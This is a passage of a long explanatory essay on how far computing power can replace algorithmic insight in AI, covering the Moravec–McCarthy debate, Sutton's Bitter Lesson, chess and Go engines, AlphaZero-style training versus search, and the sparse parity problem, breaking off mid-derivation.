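# When more computing power can replace algorithmic insight

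## What it means for compute to stand in for insight

Progress in artificial intelligence comes partly from better ideas and partly from more computing power. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train, run or search for a system. Researchers measure it in FLOP, where one FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. An algorithmic insight is an idea about method or about the structure of a problem that lets a machine do a task with less compute, or do it at all.

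Computing power and algorithmic insight can each partly make up for a lack of the other. A programmer who sees a shortcut can solve a problem on a slow machine, while one who sees none can sometimes get the same answer by brute force. Brute force means running a simple, general procedure at large scale with little knowledge of the problem built in. AI researchers have disagreed for at least fifty years about how far one can substitute for the other.

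### Moravec and McCarthy, 1976

Hans Moravec, then a doctoral student working on robot vision at Stanford, argued in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976) that AI was progressing slowly because its computers were too weak. He estimated that they needed to be about a million times more powerful.

Moravec estimated that human vision performs 10,000 simple operations a second, such as picking out edges, each on an image of a million pixels. He reasoned that the visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one such operation, and that the eye handles about ten images a second. A PDP-10, a common laboratory computer of the time, needed about 160 seconds for one operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. A separate estimate, based on the number and speed of the brain's neurons, also put the gap near a million. Electronics had been getting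 ten times cheaper every five years, and Moravec expected that a million dollars would buy the missing power within about a decade.

Moravec explained the importance of computing power by analogy with flight. Building an aircraft around a weak, heavy engine is very hard, as Samuel Langley found with his steam-powered machines, but with enough power even a shingle will fly. Engineers refined their aerodynamics after they had poor aeroplanes to learn from. He claimed that AI already had brute-force solutions to most of its problems and lacked only machines that could run them, so researchers were spending years looking for methods that needed less computing power and might not exist. More power would also let them run rival schemes and compare the results. He accused the field's leading figures of snobbery for wanting AI to resemble theoretical physics, with laws to discover, when its problems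 might be engineering ones of scale and complexity.

John McCarthy, who had given artificial intelligence its name and directed Stanford's AI laboratory, replied the same month in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He wrote that nothing guaranteed the ideas of the day would reach human-level intelligence or vision, even with a billion times the existing computing power, a thousand times more than Moravec asked for. He also thought that existing computers, programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. He granted that the shortest path might include Moravec's million-fold increase, but he called the claim that brute-force solutions were known for most AI problems "simply false".

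He then used Moravec's own numbers as a test. If human vision performs 10,000 operations a second and processes ten images a second, it performs 1,000 operations on each image. At 160 seconds per operation, a PDP-10 could process one image the same way in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, and the newer KL-10 could do it in about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If Moravec really knew how to solve vision by brute force, he could have shown the method working slowly.

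This objection to the claim that solutions were already known is hard to rebut, because a working program still works when it runs slowly. It is a much weaker objection to Moravec's other claim, that fast machines help people find solutions. At 44 hours a picture, a researcher gets about four runs a week, which is too few to develop a vision system.

McCarthy held the same view three decades later. *WHAT IS ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE?* (McCarthy, 2007) argues that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough, if only anyone had known how to program them. He thought that when a program needs a great deal of computation to match a person, its designers do not understand the mechanisms that would do the task efficiently. He applied this even to Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Nobody can test his claim about the old computers without first writing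 the program they lacked.

### The trade-off curve

Moravec kept basing his forecasts on hardware. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he estimated that the human brain performs ten trillion operations a second. He projected that supercomputers would reach that speed and that strong AI would arrive with them by about 2010. Supercomputers had passed that speed by then, but strong AI had not arrived.

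Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, built an imaginary argument with Moravec around this failure in Yudkowsky's dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He says that the arrival date of human-level AI depends on three factors:

- the computing power available over time, which people can graph;
- knowledge of cognition and algorithms, which also grows but which nobody knows how to graph;
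- the function that links them, giving the compute required at each level of knowledge, about which people know almost nothing.

In symbols, let $H(t)$ be the compute available in year $t$, $I(t)$ the insight people have by then, and $R(I)$ the least compute with which people who have insight $I$ could build the system. The system becomes possible once

$$H(t) \geq R(I(t)).$$

Moravec had a decent estimate of $H$. For $R$, he used the computing power of a brain, but Yudkowsky objects that how much a brain uses is weak evidence of how much an engineered system will need. The graph of $R$ is the trade-off curve between compute and insight. It never slopes upwards, because people who learn a better method can still use the old one.

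Yudkowsky guesses at the two extremes of the trade-off between compute and insight. In the first, researchers in 1960 have a computer of practically unlimited power but know very little about minds. Their best option might have been to run a giant evolutionary contest among computer programs until smart ones appeared, which would have taken something like $10^{43}$ operations. In the second, a textbook from the future explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995. The 1960 contest would still have required some insight, because its organisers would have had to distinguish smart programs from stupid ones. For that they would have needed a verifier, which is a procedure that uses little compute to check whether a proposed answer is right.

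In 1976, McCarthy thought that a billion times more computing power might be too little, and also that the existing power might be enough. These opinions are consistent because he believed the curve was very steep, so that the required compute was enormous with the knowledge of 1976 but modest with better knowledge. Moravec believed the field already knew enough for a millionfold increase in power to suffice.

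In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo isolates one point on the curve by holding knowledge fixed. He imagines that computers suddenly become a trillion times faster in 2016 and asks what researchers would build over the next five years. Projects that in reality used about $10^{23}$ FLOP would get $10^{35}$. McCarthy had asked nearly the same question with his factor of a billion. The answers rest on judgement, but anyone who claims that compute can replace ideas should be able to say which known method would use the extra compute and why it would keep improving.

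Economists have a standard formula for how well one input can replace another. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets it out in a discussion of AI research. With capital $K$ (here compute) and labour $L$ (here the work of researchers), output is

$$Y = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}.$$

How well compute can replace labour depends on $\rho$. With $\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$ and $\rho = 1$, output is the average of the two inputs, and enough compute makes up for any shortage of labour. With the same $\alpha$ but $\rho = -1$, one unit of labour and $K$ units of compute produce $2K/(K+1)$, so even infinite compute would only double the output from one unit of each. Most insight comes from research labour, but the two are not the same, and the value of $\rho$ for AI research is disputed. Still, the formula shows that two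 inputs can both be useful, and can replace each other a little, while a shortage of one limits output.

### Neural networks and how to price an idea

Most of the evidence about the curve comes from neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function built from layers of simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function, such as a threshold, to the result. The weights are the network's parameters, and large networks have billions of them. A computer trains the network by gradient descent. It runs the network on examples, measures the error, calculates which small change to each parameter would lower that error, makes all those changes at once, and repeats. If $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $E$ for the error and $\eta$ for a small step size, each round replaces $\theta$ with $\theta - \eta\nabla E(\theta)$. Training takes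 more arithmetic as the number of parameters or examples grows.

People do design the architecture, which determines which units feed into which and through what operations. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position of an image, so it can recognise an edge or an ear wherever one appears. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a running summary forward. A transformer lets each item in a sequence draw directly on other items, using weights it recomputes for each input. In training, it processes all the positions at once.

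Training large networks has already moved AI towards using more compute and less insight. As Yudkowsky observes, training a large network takes far more compute than the older practice of writing a program and running it. In exchange, programmers do less work and need to know less.

Researchers can measure the trade-off between compute and insight for particular methods, as opposed to human-level AI as a whole. They use the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to match an old one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines it as a function $f(C)$, where the new method needs compute $C/f(C)$ to match the performance the old method reaches with compute $C$. If the old method takes $10^{20}$ FLOP and the new one takes $10^{19}$, the gain at that point is 10.

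Writing the gain as a function matters because some improvements depend on the scale of the training run. An idea might be worth a factor of 2 in a small run and a factor of 20 in a huge one. Anyone who measures it only in each year's largest runs will see the gain rise over time and may attribute the rise to new ideas rather than to the increase in scale.

If the old method's performance levels off below the new method's, no value of $C$ closes the gap, so the ratio is undefined and compute cannot stand in for the idea. McCarthy's worry about a billion-fold increase concerned this case.

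### Sutton's "Bitter Lesson"

The best-known statement in favour of compute is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that use computation are "ultimately the most effective", and by a large margin. He names two such methods, search and learning. Search examines many possibilities, such as lines of play in a game. Learning adjusts a system from data or experience. Both can make use of more compute without more human thought about the subject.

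Sutton bases the lesson on four historical observations. Researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term, and they find it satisfying. In the long run, it plateaus and even holds back further progress. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposing approach of scaling up computation through search and learning. Sutton's explanation is that available compute hardly changes during one research project, so building in knowledge looks like one of the only ways to do better. Over a somewhat longer period, compute becomes vastly cheaper, and a system full of hand-made knowledge is often poorly suited to using the extra compute.

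One of his cases is a speech recognition competition that DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored in the 1970s. Some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, a statistical method that required much more computation, and won. Statistics and computation then gradually took over all of language processing.

Ideas still matter in Sutton's account, though the essay is easy to read as a claim that they don't. He writes that work on built-in knowledge proved a waste of researchers' time once massive computation became available and someone had found a way to use it well. Finding that way takes insight too, though about method rather than about phonemes. He also says that modern computer vision networks still use convolution and certain kinds of invariance, so some built-in structure remains.

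The physicist Michael Nielsen, in notes on Sutton's essay, complains that "ultimately" might mean five years or a hundred, which doesn't help a researcher decide what to do next. He also points to cases that Sutton leaves out. In integer factorisation, the problem of splitting a large number into primes, human understanding has contributed far more than faster hardware. In lattice field theory, a branch of particle physics, he quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer as saying that ordinary deep learning is close to hopeless until someone builds in the known symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind drew a narrower rule from such cases, that the lesson applies more where knowledge of the domain is weak or hard to express in mathematics. That version seems better supported than Sutton's, because he chose his examples from fields where compute had already proved more effective. It would also explain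 why compute mattered more than human insight in speech recognition but less in factorisation.

### When extra compute had no use

Sutton's condition about finding a means still mattered in 2011. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, recalled in a remark reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2024) that progress around then seemed to depend mainly on better algorithms. He was not sure what he would have done with a computer ten times bigger. The paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, changed his mind by presenting a system that got better at a wide range of practical tasks when people simply trained a bigger version. Now he would know exactly what to do with the bigger computer, and would then ask for more. He said better algorithms had become a bonus, though "possibly not forever".

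One man's memory is thin evidence, but a contest from a few years earlier is consistent with it. The Netflix Prize offered a million dollars for better predictions of film ratings. The winning submission of 2007, as Yudkowsky recounts, averaged the output of 107 models from about half a dozen families. Training one big model was not a good alternative at the time, because wider neural networks helped little and deeper ones failed to train. Hardware was getting cheaper, but the field had no standard design that could use much more compute to get much better results.

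### Enlarging a design and searching for one

People can use compute in place of insight in two quite different ways. They can enlarge a known design by giving more parameters, data or training time to a method that already works. They can also search for a design by using compute to try many candidate methods and find one that works.

Scaling up one design and searching through many fail for different reasons. Making a network larger does not help if its design cannot learn the task. Search fails when there are too many candidates to try, or when the searcher cannot tell that one has worked. The two methods also compete for the same compute. A laboratory that tests a thousand designs can give each, on average, only a thousandth of the compute it could have put into one.

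Moravec observed that the number of possible assemblies rises exponentially with the number of components, and that evolution and engineers both avoid searching them all by working in stages. A design with 30 yes-or-no choices, for example, has $2^{30}$ versions, about a billion. Settling the choices in six separate groups of five reduces the search to $6 \times 2^5 = 192$ versions, plus perhaps $2^6 = 64$ ways of fitting the groups together, for a total of 256. Working this way takes insight, because somebody has to know where to divide the design and how to test a part before the whole exists. Moravec added that the result will probably use more components and run less efficiently than the best possible design, but cheap compute makes that waste tolerable.

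People in the debate often say that more compute makes a problem "qualitatively easier". More compute makes any program finish sooner, so the phrase has to mean something beyond speed.

More compute can make a cruder method good enough, just as a big enough engine can make a shingle fly. Moravec gave an example from his own laboratory. A vision program in interpreted Lisp, a convenient programming language, would have needed 10 to 100 times as many computers as one in hand-written machine code, but a good Lisp program was much easier to write. Programmers with spare computing power could therefore use Lisp and avoid the harder work of writing machine code by hand.

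Karpathy's recollection suggests another reading, that more compute turns a problem of invention into one of engineering. Training a much larger network is difficult and expensive, but a company can plan, hire and budget for it, whereas it can't schedule when someone will have a new idea.

The phrase can also mean that compute lets researchers test ideas they could previously only argue about. The picture that would have taken 44 hours on Moravec's PDP-10 would take about a sixth of a second on a machine a million times faster, so researchers could run tens of thousands of trials in an afternoon. Compute then makes insight easier to gain, but people still have to think of schemes worth trying.

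## Chess and Go: searching deeper, and what deeper search could not do

Chess is good for measuring how far compute can replace insight, because rating lists put programs from different decades on one scale and many old programs still run. Go is a useful comparison because it is also a two-player game in which both sides see the whole board, yet the method that let chess programs beat the world champion never produced a strong Go program.

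### How a program looks ahead

The possible continuations from any chess position form a tree. Each branch is a legal move, and each level is one half-move, a move by one player. The tree is far too big to follow to the end of the game, so a program stops at a fixed depth and applies an evaluation function, a formula that estimates which side has the better position. *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) describes a typical program of the 1980s, in which this formula depended mostly on the value of the pieces on the board, with smaller adjustments for such things as pawn structure and king safety.

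The program then works backwards from the final positions. A position's value is the highest value White can reach from it if White is to move, or the lowest value Black can reach if Black is to move. The program applies this rule level by level until it has a value for each move available now, then plays the best one. Programmers call this procedure minimax.

This is nearly pure brute force. People supply the rules, a rough formula for evaluating positions and a search depth, and the computer searches the possible moves to that depth. But the computation required grows exponentially with depth. With $W$ moves in each position and a depth of $D$ half-moves, the search ends in $W^D$ final positions. A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average, so looking eight half-moves ahead means evaluating about $35^8$ positions, or 2.25 trillion. Looking one half-move further multiplies that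 number by 35.

### What alpha-beta pruning saves

Most of that work is unnecessary. Suppose the program is playing White and has fully examined one move, which leads to an even game. It then examines a second move, and the first reply it tries wins a knight for Black. The program can drop the second move without checking Black's other 34 replies, because they cannot make that move any better for White, and White already has a better one.

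Alpha-beta pruning applies this reasoning throughout the tree. It tracks the score each player can already guarantee and stops searching a position once its score is known to fall outside those bounds. It always finds the same value as the full search.

The saving depends on the order in which the program tries moves. If it always tries the best move first, Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved that the number of final positions falls to

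$$W^{\lceil D/2 \rceil} + W^{\lfloor D/2 \rfloor} - 1,$$

where the brackets round $D/2$ up and down. The exponent is halved because, to show that a move is bad, the program needs only one good reply to it. It must consider all the moves of one player but only one answer by the other, so the 35s in the product alternate with ones. One term in the formula counts the positions needed to prove that the value is at least so much, and the other counts those needed to prove that it is no more.

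| Depth in half-moves | Full search | Alpha-beta, best order | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 | 613 times |
| 8 | 2.25 trillion | 3.0 million | 750,000 times |
| 12 | 3.4 × 10¹⁸ | 3.7 billion | 919 million times |

Alpha-beta is therefore an exact example of an improvement that depends on scale. If a full search evaluates $C$ positions, alpha-beta with perfect ordering evaluates about $2\sqrt{C}$ at even depths, so its compute-equivalent gain is $\sqrt{C}/2$. This gain was small on the machines of the 1950s and grew as computers got faster. Alpha-beta also increases the benefit of faster computers. A tenfold speed-up lets a full search go about 0.65 half-moves deeper, compared with about 1.3 for an ideal alpha-beta search.

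A program cannot order moves perfectly, because if it could already identify the best move, it would not need to search. If it tried the worst moves first, alpha-beta would save nothing. But simple rules of thumb get close to the ideal order, such as trying captures early, along with moves that have just refuted an opponent's move elsewhere in the tree. Several researchers have reported programs whose search trees are at most 50% larger than the minimum.

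The idea can be explained in a paragraph. Knuth and Moore traced it to John McCarthy and his group at MIT. McCarthy, who later told Moravec that raw power was not enough, remarked that human players reason this way, yet Alan Turing, Claude Shannon and other early chess programmers failed to notice it. The ChessProgramming.org page *Alpha Beta* reproduces his remark.

Pruning does not prevent mistakes caused by stopping the search at a fixed depth. A program that is about to lose its queen may make pointless delaying moves until the loss falls beyond the last half-move it examines, and then count the queen as safe. Marsland gives a position in which even a program searching eight half-moves ahead can give up four pawns this way and still lose the queen. Programmers reduce this horizon effect by continuing the search through captures until the position is quiet, but in 1986 they had no theory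 for choosing which moves to include.

### Sixty years of faster chess machines

Deep Blue's 1997 win over world champion Garry Kasparov was the high point of this approach. The machine had 30 ordinary processors and 480 chips designed only for chess, and it examined 200 million positions a second. Its builders had planned the hardware using the rule that ten times the speed would add 200 points to its Elo rating.

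Elo ratings predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. If one player is $d$ points stronger, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half, is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}.$$

A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 76%.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, tested the builders' rule on chess programs from 1957 to 2019. They took ratings from games against people up to 2006 and from computer championships after that, then fitted a straight line relating the Elo ratings of 31 programs to the logarithm of positions examined per second. Each tenfold increase in compute went with 242 more Elo points, enough to raise a program's expected score against an equal opponent from 50% to 80%. They found that variation in compute accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings, and attributed the other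 12% to everything else, including better algorithms.

A straight line on a logarithmic axis means that each equal gain in rating requires multiplying compute by the same factor. Chess programs improved steadily, by about 38 points a year, because the computing power behind them grew by about 38% a year. If computing power had grown by a fixed amount each year, the yearly gains in rating would have shrunk until they were very small.

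### Old programs on new machines

A series of experiments by Hippke, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, suggests that hardware contributed less to progress in computer chess than these figures indicate. Going by the figures alone, hardware would account for nearly all of it.

Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, asked how slow a computer could be and still play at Kasparov's level with modern software. Hippke had Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of a free chess engine that uses alpha-beta search, play thousands of games against copies of itself that could examine fewer positions, and included some older engines for calibration. Hippke then worked out which historical computers could have examined enough positions in tournament time to reach that level. A 486 home computer from 1994 would have been fast enough, three years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov using a supercomputer.

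A year later Hippke revised this estimate, which had converted between machines using a general measure of processor speed. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021) used measurements of how many positions a second Stockfish examines on old processors, and moved the date when Stockfish could have matched Kasparov on a home computer to 1997. Home computers running the programs of their day did not reach that level until about 2006, so better software was still worth roughly ten years of hardware progress.

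In the revised figures, Stockfish 8 passed Kasparov's rating somewhere between 68,000 and 137,000 positions per move, fewer than the 200,000 that Deep Blue examined every millisecond. The comparison is rough, because the two programs do different amounts of work on each position and ratings from computer-only lists may not match human ratings. But the gap is large enough that it would remain even after substantial corrections for these differences.

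Hippke also found that the benefit of extra speed depends on how fast the engine already is. Stockfish 8 lost only 62 points when its search was cut to an eighth, from its full 17.5 million positions a move to 2.2 million. It lost 813 points when the same eightfold cut took it from 34,000 positions to 4,300. The gains also flatten for Houdini 3, another engine, but starting at a higher speed, so the exact shape of the curve depends on the program. The figure of 242 points per tenfold increase in speed is therefore an average of large gains on weak machines and very small gains on strong ones.

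Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked for the reverse test, with old software on a new machine. Hippke tried Rebel 6, a strong engine of the 1990s, against a current Stockfish. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so Hippke could not measure how much better it was. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) therefore compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much compute to match the newer version.

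Over the same eight years, a good home processor became about eight times faster at running Stockfish. Giving Stockfish 3 that much extra compute raised its rating by 189 points. The full gap between the versions is 379 points on a rating list that includes many engines. It is 631 points in the Stockfish team's own tests, where versions play only each other and the differences come out larger. Hippke concluded that compute explained 30 to 50% of the improvement. Counting in doublings of compute avoids choosing between the rating scales. The hardware improved by three doublings and the software by the equivalent of five, so compute accounts for about 38% of the total.

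### Why the estimates differ

Thompson and colleagues credit compute with 88% of the variation in chess ratings, and Hippke credits it with less than half of the improvement. Much of the difference comes from the fact that hardware and software improved together. Suppose a program's rating really depends on both compute $C$ and software quality $A$:

$$\text{Elo} = a\log C + b\log A.$$

If software has improved in step with hardware, so that $\log A = k\log C$, then

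$$\text{Elo} = (a + bk)\log C.$$

Anyone who plots ratings against compute alone will get a perfect fit and attribute all of the programmers' work to compute. A high percentage of variation in ratings explained by compute therefore cannot show that software mattered little.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* describes a 2008 jump in the top rating on a Swedish list, equal to about four years of normal progress. The list's organisers had moved some programs to a much faster computer at the same time as a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took first place. Someone who knew only the top rating and the computer's speed would have attributed the whole jump to the faster computer.

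Thompson and colleagues accept part of this point, saying that their figure for compute implicitly includes the changes in algorithms needed to use it. They base their claim that compute causes better performance on engineers' experiments rather than on the fitted line. They also tested whether a bigger change in compute from one program to the next goes with a bigger change in rating. In this test, the chess estimate fell to 93 points per tenfold increase in compute, with a standard error of 55, and compute explained only 3% of the variation. The test is severe, because programmers may need years to make good use of a new machine. Still, it means that the 88% comes almost entirely from compute and ratings both rising over time.

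Hippke's tests avoid this problem by changing one thing at a time, which makes them better evidence about the shares. But they cover only one program, Stockfish, over eight years, and its two versions played only games of 30 seconds or less. The 62 years that Thompson and colleagues studied included a long period when builders moved to ever larger machines, so compute may really have contributed more in that period than between 2013 and 2021.

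Part of what Hippke counts as better algorithms came from using compute to search for better designs, and neither study measures how much. Stockfish's developers test a change by playing thousands of fast games between the old and new versions. Since version 12, the program has also used a small neural network to evaluate positions, and training that network took compute.

The studies differ much less on how much a given program gains from a faster machine. Hippke's 189 points for eight times the compute is equivalent to 209 for ten times, close to the 242 points from the historical record and the 200 that Deep Blue's builders assumed.

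### Why the same method failed at Go

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board and try to surround territory. After each side has moved once, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, so a search eight half-moves deep would end in about 7.8 billion positions even with perfect alpha-beta pruning, 2,600 times as many as in chess.

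A fast enough computer could make up for that factor. The harder problem was evaluating the positions at the end of the search. In chess, adding up the pieces gives a crude but useful evaluation. In Go, every stone is identical, and its worth depends on whether its group will survive, which may not become clear for dozens of moves. Nobody could write a good formula for this, and searching a few moves deeper didn't help much because the program couldn't tell who was winning there either. McCarthy likewise wrote that the ideas that work for chess are "inadequate for go". In 1997, the year of Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go.

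The way forward was Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programmers adopted in 2006. It repeats four steps many thousands of times:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the moves that have done well so far, with some allowance for moves the program has rarely tried.
2. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, add it.
3. Play the rest of the game from there with quick, largely random moves, and count the score.
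4. Record the result at every position along the path.

The program then usually plays the move it has tried most often. Random games are badly played, but a position from which White wins 70% of them is probably better for White than one from which White wins 40%. The method needs no formula for judging an unfinished game, because the program can apply the rules to a finished one and find the winner with little computation. The tree also grows unevenly, with most of the program's effort spent on promising moves.

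This idea made extra compute useful. Programs soon reached the level of a strong amateur on a small 9 × 9 board. In 2008 MoGo's creators moved the program to supercomputers, and Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of Go hardware peaked sharply at that point.

Random games are a noisy guide, however, and professionals could still beat these programs. AlphaGo, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, added neural networks trained on human games and then on games it played against itself. A policy network selected moves worth examining. A value network estimated who would win, which gave AlphaGo something close to the evaluation function that nobody had been able to write. It beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in 2016.

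AlphaGo also used much more hardware than Deep Blue. Thompson and colleagues estimate that it had about 75 times as many processors, each about 100 times better, for a ratio of roughly 7,500. This is an order-of-magnitude guess, because they did not know the exact processor count and assumed that each of AlphaGo's roughly 2,250 chips was worth 16 of IBM's processors, a figure they say may be far too low.

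A Go program built like Deep Blue would have gained little from 7,500 times as much computing power. Even with perfect pruning, searching one half-move deeper in Go takes about $\sqrt{250}$, or 16, times as much computation, so the program could have searched only about three half-moves deeper. AlphaGo's networks and new search method made the extra power useful, but they probably would not have beaten Lee Sedol without it.

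Go's historical record also looks different from that of chess. Thompson and colleagues compared 104 Go results since 1990 and found that a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of 246 Elo points, almost the same as in chess, but compute explained only 49% of the variation. This would be consistent with a few new methods having produced much of the improvement. Even the 49% may overstate the effect of compute, since programs with the new methods also ran on bigger machines.

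### Exchanging training for search

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor program from 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone, without human games. One network takes in the position and produces both a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search uses these outputs to choose better moves than the network would choose alone. AlphaZero plays itself using this search, and training then adjusts the network to imitate the search's choices and predict the results of the games. The improved network makes the next round of searches stronger, and the cycle repeats.

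Sutton counts such programs as victories for search and learning, and in AlphaZero each improves the other. Its designers can use more compute either to train the network for longer or to let the finished program search more before each move. The second option uses test-time compute, meaning compute used to answer a question after training is over.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how playing strength changes with training compute. Chess and Go needed too much compute, so Jones used Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Another program plays Hex perfectly on boards this small, which gave the ratings a fixed upper limit. Between random and perfect play, ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points. Adding one row and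 one column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Strength increased smoothly with compute, without the sudden jump that Jones had thought might appear if a network hit on a key idea.

On the 9 × 9 board, ten times more training compute replaced about 15 times as much search at the same playing strength. In symbols, the search compute needed for a given strength follows

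$$C_{\text{search}} \propto C_{\text{training}}^{-1.18},$$

since $10^{1.18}$ is about 15. A program that searches 64 positions per move could get by with about four after ten times as much training. The exchange stops at one position, because the program must run its network at least once.

This rate makes training the better use of compute only if the program will play many moves, because training a network usually takes vastly more compute than a single search. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move in one position, while training has to prepare the network for every position that might arise.

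*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar smooth gains from training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, which supports the general pattern. But nobody has shown that the factor of 15 holds outside Hex.

### Grandmaster chess without search

If training can replace search, a large enough network might play good chess with no search at all. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested this at DeepMind in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in the positions from 10 million online games, spending a twentieth of a second on each move, which gave them 15.3 billion examples. They trained transformers to predict these estimates. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

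The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. It cannot have memorised the answers, because nearly every game soon reaches positions outside its training data. Against other programs on the same site, its rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that computer opponents may punish its occasional tactical errors more severely, and that ratings from the two groups of opponents may not be comparable. When the network's top five moves all seemed certain to win, it often switched between plans, so the researchers let Stockfish choose among those moves.

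The program does not search during play, but everything it learned came from estimates that Stockfish had produced by searching. Those estimates took the equivalent of 8,864 days on a single processor. The researchers did the searching in advance and stored an approximate version of the results in the network. To do this, they needed a chess program that was already strong.

In a tournament among the programs, the 270-million-parameter network rated 2299, while the Stockfish engine it was trained to copy rated 2711. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters had added 234 points, and going from 136 million to 270 million added another 40. Each rating had a margin of error of about 15 points. Ruoss and colleagues could not say whether larger networks would close the gap or whether that would take a new idea.

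Search still helped the other programs in the tournament. AlphaZero rated 1992 when it used its value estimates without looking further ahead and 2470 with 400 search steps per move. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program with the same basic design, rated 2418 and 2858 under the same two conditions. Leela's network without search was almost as strong as AlphaZero with search.

One idea that improved Leela's later networks was to let them learn which squares are related. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, noticed that standard ways of encoding position in a transformer are built on the assumption that nearby items matter most. On a chessboard, a bishop may matter most to a square at the far end of its diagonal. They gave the network adjustable numbers for each pair of squares so that it could learn such relationships. This raised a small model's rate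 of predicting the right move by 1.83 percentage points over the simplest scheme. Doubling the model's size added about 1.5 points, slightly less than the idea did.

Monroe and Chalmers also report a much larger advantage. Their biggest model matched DeepMind's 270-million-parameter network on puzzles, and beat its rating, with about 30 times less compute per move. Most of that saving comes from needing fewer runs rather than from the new scheme. Their model picks a move in one run, while the DeepMind network needs a run for each of roughly 20 legal moves. Per run, the saving is less than twofold. Picking moves in one run works only if the network's first choice is good enough, so the better design and different training data may still account for part of the overall saving.

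Monroe and Chalmers' networks also handled positions that deep search got wrong. In one computer championship game, Leela, using a network they had trained, was losing to Stockfish but built a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side cannot break. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still rated itself the equivalent of about seven pawns ahead. It continued to show a winning advantage for over 100 moves, but the game ended in a draw. A fortress is almost the worst case for a search of limited depth, because the extra pieces count as an advantage at every depth the program can reach. Without searching, their largest model estimated a 76% chance of a draw. Monroe and Chalmers chose this example to show their model at its best, so it is little evidence of how often such positions arise.

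Later networks that play without search are stronger still. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes Leela's BT4 network as playing at grandmaster level from its move probabilities alone, though the match it reports is only a 5–0 win over one human player rated above 2100. The best chess programs still combine search with neural networks. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) names Stockfish 17 as the strongest engine at the time, and Stockfish 17 uses alpha-beta search with a small neural network that evaluates the positions it reaches.

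## The parity puzzle: how size and training time replace knowing the answer's form

In chess and Go, hardware and software improved together, so it is hard to say how much of one would have replaced a given amount of the other. Researchers can come close to calculating this for sparse parity, a much simpler problem. They know an efficient method for solving it, and they can count the possibilities that a learner without that method has to rule out.

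### The hidden switches

Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, describe the problem as a light bulb with $n$ switches. Only $k$ of the switches affect the bulb, and flipping any one of those always changes whether it is on or off. The learner sees random settings of all the switches and the resulting state of the bulb, and has to work out which $k$ switches matter. In terms of bits, each example is a string of $n$ random zeros and ones, and its label is 1 if the sum of the $k$ relevant bits is odd and 0 if it is even.

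If a rule uses three of 50 bits, there are 19,600 possible sets of relevant bits. The number rises to about 17 trillion if the rule uses ten of 100 bits.

The learner needs very few examples to identify the right set. A wrong set predicts each label correctly only half the time, so each new example rules out about half of the wrong sets that remain. After 15 examples, on average fewer than one wrong set remains of the 19,600 candidates, and after 44, the same is true of the 17 trillion. The examples also serve as a verifier, because checking a proposed set against them takes little computation, so the hard part is finding the right set.

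Someone who knows that the rule is a parity can avoid searching. Let $s_i$ be 1 if bit $i$ matters and 0 if it does not. Each example, with bits $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and label $y$, then gives a linear equation:

$$s_1x_1 + s_2x_2 + \dots + s_nx_n = y \pmod 2.$$

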